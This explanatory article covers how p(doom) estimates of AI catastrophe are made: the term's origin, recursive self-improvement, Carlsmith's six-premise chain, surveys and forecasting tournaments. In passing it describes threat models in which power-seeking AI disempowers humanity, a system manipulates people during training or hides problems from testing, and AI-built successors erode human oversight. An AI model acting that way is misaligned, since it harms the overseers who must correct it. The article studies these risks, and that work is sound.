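# P(doom): how estimates of AI catastrophe are made and used, and why figures from before and after recursive self-improvement are hard to compare

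## What is p(doom), and what is recursive self-improvement?

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable, irreversible disaster. AI researchers, company heads, forecasters and journalists ask one another for the figure, usually as a percentage, and the answers range from almost zero to near certainty.

Discussions of p(doom) often turn to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. For most of the field's history people did this research, and AI improved only as fast as they could think, write code and run experiments. Two forecasts that both give a p(doom) of 10% describe rather different situations if one is about AI built by people and the other is about AI that builds its own successors.

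### Subjective probability

Suppose a woman waiting outside a cinema says there is a 70% chance that her friend, who is often late, will arrive before the film starts. The figure is her degree of confidence, given what she knows about the friend, the traffic and the time. She has not counted anything, and this evening will happen only once. Someone who has just seen the same friend asleep on a sofa might say 5%, and neither person would have miscalculated. Philosophers call this kind of probability subjective because it depends on the information a person has. It can still be checked to some extent. If the woman makes many such predictions, about seven in ten of those she gives a 70% chance should come true.

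Other probabilities are based on counts. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. No such records exist for civilisations that built advanced AI, so a p(doom) is like the woman's number, not Graunt's. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* likewise says that a person who gives a figure of 20% does not mean that doom followed in 20% of past cases. Although the word "doom" can suggest that a catastrophe is inevitable, the person is claiming only that it has a 20% chance of happening.

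Some people who give p(doom) figures admit that they are guessing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

"Doom" most often means that everyone dies, but Axios found that some people also count the collapse of civilisation, or a future in which humans survive but no longer control their society. In the usual scenarios, either people use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, or an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. The time limit also varies and is often unstated. The podcast host Lex Fridman apparently means AI killing everyone at any time in the future, according to Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024).

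### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a sceptical comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and in the future of AI. Tyler wrote, "I was wondering why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated," and suggested that the reason was that frightening people is good marketing. Tyler was referring to the end of the world in general, and gave two examples: the Doomsday Clock, which had stood near midnight for half a century, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had drawn attention by printing a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*.

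By 2010 Tyler was applying the term to AI, in an argument about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. This was a small nonprofit funded by donations from people worried about intelligent machines, and it later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Tyler advised anyone curious about p(doom) not to ask an organisation that raises money to prevent doom. The people most convinced that the figure was high would be the most likely to work there, and the organisation would have a reason to keep its estimate high.

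Accounts of the term's origin disagree. Some date it to 2010, but the May 2009 comment is earlier. Cosmos Institute describes it as an inside joke in the late 2000s among rationalists, the community around LessWrong. That date fits, though Tyler was mocking part of that community more than joking with it. It is also unclear whether today's users got the term from Tyler, because no use from the eleven years after the comment seems to have been found.

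The term appears again on 6 November 2021, in one of a series of long written conversations that MIRI hosted about whether advanced AI would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, was describing how a system might start to manipulate people during its training. He was talking to Rohin Shah, a researcher in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Shah replied that the story depended on the programmers not being worried by this early sign, and called that point "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that their disagreement might depend on it. In the log, which MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Shah uses the term without explaining it and Yudkowsky answers without asking what it means. The term was probably already in private use, or it was simply easy to understand. "P(X)" is standard notation for the probability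 of X, and "doom" was a common word in that circle, so two people could well have combined them independently.

The term began in 2009 as a jibe at doomsayers and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and well-known scientists, including Hinton, began to warn publicly about AI. That July, ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) reported that AI experts were asking each other "What's your p(doom)?", half as a joke. The term reached the wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, published a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among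 people who had not known that researchers calculated such odds.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement begins with an AI system good enough at AI development to design a more powerful version of itself. That version is better at AI development, so it can design a still more powerful one, and the cycle repeats. This definition comes from the newsletter The Attack Surface, whose author interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities on the subject. The author expects physical limits and other constraints to stop the cycle eventually, but reports that many researchers expect the systems to be far beyond human ability by then.

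Journalists sometimes use the phrase more loosely. A Reuters report from late September 2026, which The Jerusalem Post published as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, defines it as the ability to keep learning and gaining new capabilities with little or no human involvement. A system that kept learning at its job but never worked on the design of another model would meet that definition without starting any loop.

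AI that helps researchers differs from AI that sets the pace of research. A hypothetical team needs ten weeks to test a new way of training models: two to decide what to try, five to write the code, two to run it and one to work out whether the result is real. A model that writes the code in an afternoon cuts this to about five weeks. The team now works twice as fast, but an even better coding model would save almost no more time, because the remaining weeks go to human judgement and computing. AI begins to set the pace when it also chooses what to try and judges the results well enough that the work no longer waits for a person. A better model then shortens every step except the computer runs, which also speeds up work on the next model.

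As of late 2026, the most detailed public account of how far this had gone was Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June of that year, which divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023, people wrote the code. From 2023 to 2025, they had chatbots produce short snippets, which they copied across by hand. Since then, agents have written and edited whole files. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that engineers were also shipping about eight times as much code as before 2025.

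These figures describe the five weeks in the middle of the invented project. Producing eight times as much code does not mean making eight times as much progress, and the share of code that Claude writes does not show who decides what the code is for. Anthropic said in June that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor autonomously, and that reaching this point was not inevitable. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that developers still had to do the last step themselves, checking the code line by line, because the AI too often invented something that did not work. A researcher named Yang told the magazine that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". If a system cannot tell whether its new design is any good, self-improvement may stop after one round. At the end of September, the current and former laboratory employees in the Reuters report still described self-improvement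 as in the future, though not far off.

No agreed date or test marks the passage from one phase to the other. If the test is the share of code written by AI, Anthropic crossed the line at some point between early 2025 and the spring of 2026. If the test is a model that designs its successor unaided, nobody has crossed it yet. Both readings are reasonable. Because the change is gradual, the date of a p(doom) estimate doesn't establish which phase the person had in mind. Hubinger's ten-year figure may well cover both.

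Recursive self-improvement bears fairly directly on p(doom). Anthropic argues that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, much more depends on how well people can secure them, monitor them and shape their behaviour, and the risk of losing control may rise. People who write and test each new model have many chances to notice problems with it. If models did that work, people would have fewer chances and less time to notice them.

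### What "high variance" can mean

If doom is coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is its probability. The variance is 0.09 when p is 10% and 0.25 when p is 50%. Since this variance follows from the probability and adds no information to it, someone who calls p(doom) figures "high variance" cannot mean it quite as a statistician would.

An error bar on a probability does not work in the ordinary way. Suppose a forecaster finds two views of AI equally believable, one on which the chance of doom is 2% and another on which it is 18%. The forecaster's probability of doom is the average, 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18% = 10%. For a single bet on the outcome, "10%, give or take 8" is equivalent to a plain 10%, so the "give or take 8" must describe something other than the chance of the event.

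It may be about *spread*, the distance between different people's estimates. Axios' list includes both Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist who has said 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It may be about *fragility*, how far one person's estimate would move if an assumption or a piece of evidence changed. The estimate of the woman outside the cinema would drop from 70% to nearly zero if she read "just woke up" on her phone, but no text message would change the 50% she gives to a coin landing heads. Or it may be about *drift*, the movement of one person's estimate over time. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reproduces a 2023 remark by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier.

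Any of these can occur without the others. A hundred researchers might all say 10%, with no spread, and each be ready to double that figure after the next surprising result. Two people at opposite extremes might keep the same estimates for decades. Drift usually means that an estimate was fragile, but a fragile estimate will stay unchanged for years if no relevant evidence arrives.

Much of the public alarm of September 2026 came from confusion about fragility, or how easily new evidence would change an estimate. Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can stand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders compare it with a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash. An engineer's 10% for an aircraft would rest on test flights and failure records, so one more flight would hardly change it. A researcher's 10% for AI might halve or double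 within a month. A passenger who has to decide now whether to board faces the same odds in both cases, but could gain more by waiting for new evidence if the estimate is fragile.

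## How does a person arrive at a figure?

People usually arrive at a p(doom) in one of three ways. They weigh everything they know at once and name a number, they split the path to disaster into steps and multiply the probabilities, or they move towards the numbers of people they trust. Many figures mix these methods, and the choice of method can make the result several times higher or lower.

### Direct judgement

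Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2023 that the chance of AI killing her before 2100 was about 20%, "off the top of my head". In 2011, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes both remarks.

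A direct judgement can draw on knowledge that a person would struggle to set out in steps, as when a mechanic hears that an engine is about to fail, but nobody else can see what went into it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, came to about 20% in 2023 after he asked people to convince him not to worry and nobody did. The LessWrong post *Why I think P(AI doom) ≈ 20%* gives the same figure, for the period to 2100, and much the same main reason. Its author doubts that anyone can calculate the number exactly, but thinks that stating one at least lets other people ask why it isn't 80% or 1%.

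The lack of a good counterargument explains why these figures are not close to zero, but not why they are 20% rather than 40%. It also gives a critic no particular step to dispute.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) lists the steps behind its estimate. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considered one kind of disaster, in which AI systems with aims that nobody intended take power from humanity and keep it, and asked whether it would happen by 2070. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

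1. It becomes possible and affordable to build the dangerous kind of system: 65%. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could do with more power. Carlsmith based the number on his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute theirs.
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems: 80%. Planning and awareness of the world seem useful for a great many tasks. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work instead.
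3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to release: 40%. Developers select for good behaviour without directly controlling or understanding a system's aims. On the other hand, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless a system actively hid them.
4. Some of the released systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%. Competition pushes the less careful developers to take risks and the others to follow. Smaller accidents might, however, prompt people to act in time.
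5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is a long way from losing control of the world.
6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity: 95%.

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. He thought he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% partly with his mood.

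Multiplying many probabilities together makes the result very sensitive to small changes in each one. Six steps at 80% each give 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%, while six steps at 60% each give 0.6⁶ ≈ 5%. Few people could confidently say whether an unfamiliar claim about the future deserves 80% or 60%, but using the higher figure at every step makes the answer more than five times as large. Carlsmith's six numbers give the same result as six steps at about 61% each.

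By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and he later wrote an essay about such changes of mind. His 2022 note gives no new values for the premises, but modest increases would have been enough. For example, raising the two 65% premises to 75%, the 80% premise to 92% and the two 40% premises to 46% brings the product to 10.4%.

Carlsmith put less weight on recursive self-improvement than some earlier writers, though he acknowledged that it could shorten the time available for correcting failures. This would most directly affect his fifth premise, for which he chose 40% to allow for the world getting "its act together" after serious damage. Doubling that percentage would double his overall estimate.

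Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the same six premises without first looking at Carlsmith's. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he got 3%, then about 4% after deciding that his probability for the fourth premise was too low. His result is close to Carlsmith's, but this is only weak confirmation because both men used the same premises.

### How 2.76% became 17.42%

Liam Robins, a blogger in Washington, published the forum post *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* on 12 June 2025 and another, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, on 6 August 2026. He revised the first post on 23 June 2025, and its title has carried the figure 3.38% since then, as the show notes to Liron Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* confirm.

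Both posts use a list of eleven reassuring claims that Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI risk, calls the "Doom Train". The idea is that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Robins merged two, left out a third as impossible to quantify, and gave each remaining claim a probability of being true. He combined these probabilities into what he calls an inside view, then adjusted it for outside considerations.

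| | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people at all significant mental tasks won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People will spot a misaligned AI and stop it | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
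| People can align superintelligent AI | 20% | 20% |
| If they do, peace follows | 80% | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare humanity | 1% | 1% |
| Inside view of doom | 30.63% | 42.22% |
| Past predictions of doom have failed | × 0.75 | dropped |
| Superforecasters expect no disaster | × 0.2 | 60% weight on 0.88% |
| Developers and officials seem unworried | × 0.6 | dropped |
| Final p(doom) | 2.76% | 17.42% |

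Robins's final figure rose by a factor of 6.3. Changes to the argument about AI multiplied it by about 1.4, and changes to the outside adjustments by about 4.6. The new inside view with the 2025 adjustments would have given him 3.8%, while the old inside view with the new adjustments would have given him 12.8%. A year of news accounts for less of the rise in the inside view than it might seem, because the revision of June 2025 had already raised it to 37.5%.

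In 2025 the three outside factors multiplied the inside view by 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.09, so someone who applied them to an inside view of 100% would have arrived at a 9% chance of doom.

Robins gave reasons for dropping two of the factors. He decided that most earlier prophets of doom, unlike the scientists who now warn about AI, knew little about the things they feared, and that no living person could have observed a past human extinction. The second reason is only partly convincing, because many failed prophecies were about famine, tyranny or war, which would have left witnesses. He had also assumed in 2025 that developers would stop if they expected AI to kill their families. By 2026 he thought that competition could keep worried people working, and more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories had signed a statement asking the US government to help slow the pace of AI development.

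The largest change was in how Robins accounted for superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. In 2025 Robins had multiplied his own estimate by 0.2 to account for their view. In 2026 he took a weighted average of their estimate and his, which stood at 42.22% before this adjustment: 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%. The superforecasters' estimate contributes only about half a percentage point, so the result is close to 40% of Robins's prior estimate.

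Robins calls the 60% weight "largely arbitrary". A weight of 80% would have given about 9%. He also mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log odds with the same 60% weight gives about 5%. The second decimal place in 17.42% is therefore meaningless, and the first digit depends on a choice for which he knew of no established rule.

A direct judgement may also have influenced the calculation. Before writing the first post, Robins believed that p(doom) was between 1% and 5%. He pointed out that his result fell in the middle of that range and said readers should be suspicious of the coincidence.

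### Do long chains push the answer down?

The best-known objection to chains is that they make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

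The multiplication is sound. For three steps, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B), where the vertical bar means "given". Yudkowsky objects to the numbers people put in. He says they don't adjust each later step enough for the success of the earlier ones, forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome, and avoid extreme probabilities. A person who never goes above 80% for any step can make the final probability as low as they like by adding steps.

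Suppose three trains each run on time on half of all winter days. If their delays are unrelated, all three run on time on 12.5% of days. If snow causes every delay, they are all on time on the same days, and the figure is 50%. Carlsmith's premises may also share causes. His probability for the fifth premise applies to a world where careless developers have already released dangerous systems and no one has prevented a trillion dollars of damage. That world is probably worse than average at dealing with what comes next, and it is difficult to imagine fully from the present one.

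*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives some evidence that this matters in practice. A group of superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's argument. Their median probabilities for its six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall probability that all six were true was 1%. The gap fits Yudkowsky's objection but doesn't prove it, because multiplying a group's medians can give a number that no member would have reached.

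Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made every step conditional on the ones before, and had left out other routes because he thought one was much likelier than the rest. He asked for more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy, which seems fair, as a single election upset is little evidence of a method's general accuracy. He added that listing the steps guards against the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how much can go wrong with a plan.

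Carlsmith answers that some events do need many things to happen, and that a person who skips the steps can easily overlook this. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He gave this check little weight because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

A chain of conditions can also describe the path to safety. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticises Carlsmith for asking what must happen for catastrophe to occur rather than what must happen for humanity to reach lasting safety. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI lists things that have to go right; for example, a leading organisation needs enough time, researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. He puts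 the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the list contains the conditions for doom or for survival. If doom requires six things and each has an 80% chance, p(doom) is 26%. If survival requires six things and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 26% and p(doom) is 74%. Anyone who finds both lists plausible has given doom and survival a combined probability of 52%, when the two should add up to 100%. Working through both lists is therefore a useful test, though it can't show which list contains the mistake.

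Soares expected to be accused of committing the same fallacy in reverse. He agrees that his requirements are correlated, because a civilisation that could meet one could probably meet others. He therefore accepts that the chance of survival can't be lower than the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks humanity is not very competent, and cites the American government's response to COVID-19. This reply is reasonable, though it means the 90% figure depends mainly on one broad judgement about people, and much less on the length of the list. A commenter called titotal noticed that, in the list, Soares also takes it for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

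Combining many separate routes to disaster can also inflate an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each route produces a very large total. With ten independent routes at 5% each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the right figure for each is 2%, the total is about 18%. According to the post, people rarely do this calculation openly. More often, they say that things could go wrong in many ways and leave the listener to imagine a high number.

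### Deferring to other people

Geoffrey Hinton usually puts the existential threat from AI at 10% to 20%, but in 2024 he said that he actually thought it was above 50%. He said he didn't usually give the higher figure because other people thought the threat was lower. He reached the 10% to 20% range by taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew. The higher figure is his *independent impression*, based on his own reasoning alone, while the lower is an *all-things-considered estimate*, which also allows for what other informed people think. When BBC Radio 4 asked Hinton about the danger, he gave only the lower figure, as ZME Science reported, so listeners could not have known from his answer how far he had adjusted his estimate towards his colleagues'.

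A person can honestly report either figure, but the two suit different purposes. Somebody deciding what to do should normally use the all-things-considered estimate, since other people may have noticed things that they missed. Somebody averaging opinions needs independent impressions, because otherwise the average counts some people's evidence twice.

If Anna's independent impression is 50% and Ben's and Carla's are each 10%, the average of the three is 23.3%. Anna might talk to the other two and give this average as her own figure, while Ben and Carla consult no one and still say 10%. A journalist who averages the published numbers would then get (23.3% + 10% + 10%) ÷ 3 = 14.4%. This counts Ben's and Carla's views twice, once in their own answers and again in Anna's, and reduces the weight on Anna's reasoning from a third to a ninth. Surveys can go wrong in the same way if some respondents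 defer to others and some don't.

If all three had deferred fully, each would have said 23.3%. The average would then be right, but a reader might mistake the matching figures for three independent estimates, and would not learn that one of the three privately put the chance of disaster at 50%.

In 2025, Robins multiplied by 0.2 to account for the superforecasters, then by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed and by 0.6 because AI companies were carrying on with their work. The superforecasters must have known both facts already, so Robins probably counted the same evidence against doom more than once.

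Carlsmith's 5% also makes some allowance for other people's views. He had tried, "hazily", to account for his friends and colleagues being unusually worried about AI, and for detailed visions of the future tending to be wrong. When the superforecasters gave 1%, he lowered his estimate only a little, partly because he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. But if a higher number from them would have made him more worried, he had to let a lower one reduce his worry at least slightly. A reader who takes the midpoint of his 5% and their 1% is therefore adjusting for the sceptics' views a second time.

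## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments find, and how much depends on the asking?

Surveys and forecasting tournaments put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of people, which gives a better sample of opinion than a few famous names. In 2023, AI researchers typically gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 2022, superforecasters gave 0.38% to extinction by 2100. Both results are now historical, from before AI agents wrote most of the code at a company like Anthropic. The two groups also answered different questions, which explains a good part of the gap between their estimates.

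### AI researchers in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. For the 2023 round, it collected the names of everyone who had published at six leading venues the year before and found email addresses for 92% of them (20,066 people). That October, 2,778 people replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results two years later in a journal article, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

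Nearly all the respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

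This is a conditional estimate with no time limit. A researcher who gave 10% here, but thought there was only a 50% chance that anyone would ever build such machines, would put the overall risk from them at 5%.

Each respondent also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

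| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways together. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. People like round numbers, and few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other as soon as half of a group gives at least 10%. The share who did so was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about control, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The medians therefore don't show that researchers double their estimate of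 the risk when they think about control.

Wording had much larger effects on the dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take until high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of being feasible, and their answers came to 17 years. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible after a given number of years, and their answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every *task* but 2116 for machines that could do every *occupation*, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. An estimate of the risk of doom by 2070 would differ greatly depending on which of these two dates it used.

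Respondents also considered recursive self-improvement, though not by that name. The survey described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this an "even chance" of being broadly correct. Respondents also answered a differently worded question about the chance of a dramatic acceleration after high-level machine intelligence arrives. Their median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. None of the extinction questions told respondents whether to assume such an acceleration, so their 5% averages over both cases, and readers can't work out from it what respondents would have said about either one.

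### The people who did not reply

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and about 85% of them never answered. Of those who did, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome. That is roughly 1,600 people, so the survey establishes this view for only 8% of the researchers contacted. Applying the 58% figure to the rest requires a reason to think that they resemble the people who replied.

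Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a prominent computer scientist, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already expected doom. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's results would be too high.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents received $50, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Its best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines before. They had little reason to join a survey to spread alarm, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

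That does not account for people like Dietterich, who knew the survey's topic and chose not to respond. AI Impacts guesses from a tiny poll that such people could make up about 10% of those who didn't reply. If that is right, and if all of them would have answered 0% while the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents, about 53% of the whole group would still give at least 5%, so the median would not change.

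The meaning of the 5% is less clear. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of it refers to literal extinction, because the questions also covered permanent disempowerment, and some respondents wrote in other disasters. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity left out permanent disempowerment.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports on a later University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that, on the whole, they are not concerned about this threat. AI Impacts objects that only 4% of the people contacted responded. Even so, the two findings are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought that AI-generated falsehoods deserved substantial or extreme concern.

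*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the questions are too different to show by how much. Researchers' p(doom) also can't be inferred from whether they favour slowing down. Someone with a p(doom) of 2% might want to slow down, and someone at 20% might not, if they thought a less careful developer would take the lead.

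### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to get more considered answers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimate the chances of various disasters. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds, with prizes for good arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

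| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

"Extinction" here included any fall in the human population below 5,000. After four months of debate, the experts' estimate of that risk by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters'.

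The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the distant dates it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters also guess what the other participants will say and score well if they guess accurately. Those who guessed best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for the whole group.

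This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right. The top fifth consisted of five experts. The superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, who are a small circle and often discuss forecasts together. Their record of accuracy comes mostly from short-range questions. Hadshar does not claim that either group is more reliable on this subject.

A survey after the tournament gave more evidence about the source of the disagreement. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the superforecasters' median was 3%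 and the experts' was 7%.

Without the assumption, the experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters'. With it, the ratio fell to six, and adding another century reduced it to a little over two. Much of the disagreement was apparently about when powerful AI would arrive and cause harm. The exact ratios don't matter much, because these were quick answers from a subset of the participants and the follow-up defined extinction less carefully.

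The two best-known results look less contradictory when their questions are compared. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers only the period to 2100 and includes the chance that powerful AI never arrives. The researchers' 5% is for long-run outcomes if machines surpass human workers. It has no time limit and may include disasters short of extinction. When the superforecasters assumed that general AI would arrive and looked ahead to 2200, they gave 3%.

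Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, so a low estimate of AI risk did not mean indifference to it.

In 2023 the institute studied the disagreement further in a smaller project with 22 people. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group, all of them experts, gave a median of 20%. After weeks of reading and debate, neither group had moved far towards the other.

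The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, so their main disagreement was not about the next few years. The two groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The sceptics thought AI could do serious harm, but they mostly expected the world to change more slowly and people to have more time to respond.

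### Mean and median

The medians don't show how widely estimates varied within each group. For extinction from AI by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. For 2030, their estimates differed by a factor of about ten billion.

When estimates vary widely, the choice of average can matter more than the choice of experts. If five people answer 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 3% and 50%, the median is 0.4% but the mean is about 10.7%.

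- The median, the middle answer, is 0.4%.
- The mean is 53.4101% ÷ 5, or about 10.7%.
- The geometric mean, which multiplies the five answers and takes the fifth root, is about 0.14%.

One person's answer of 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 10.7 percentage points. If that person answered 90%, the mean would rise to 18.7%, while the median would stay at 0.4%. If the most sceptical person raised their estimate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the mean and median would barely change, but the geometric mean would rise to 0.36%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other four.

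The institute uses the median because it best describes a typical member of the group, but the median is not always the best estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks each of the five people is equally likely to be right should use the mean, just as a forecaster who gives equal weight to 2% and 18% should say 10%. But a reader may not trust all five equally, and one who trusts the fifth person half as much as the others will get a weighted mean of about 6.3%.

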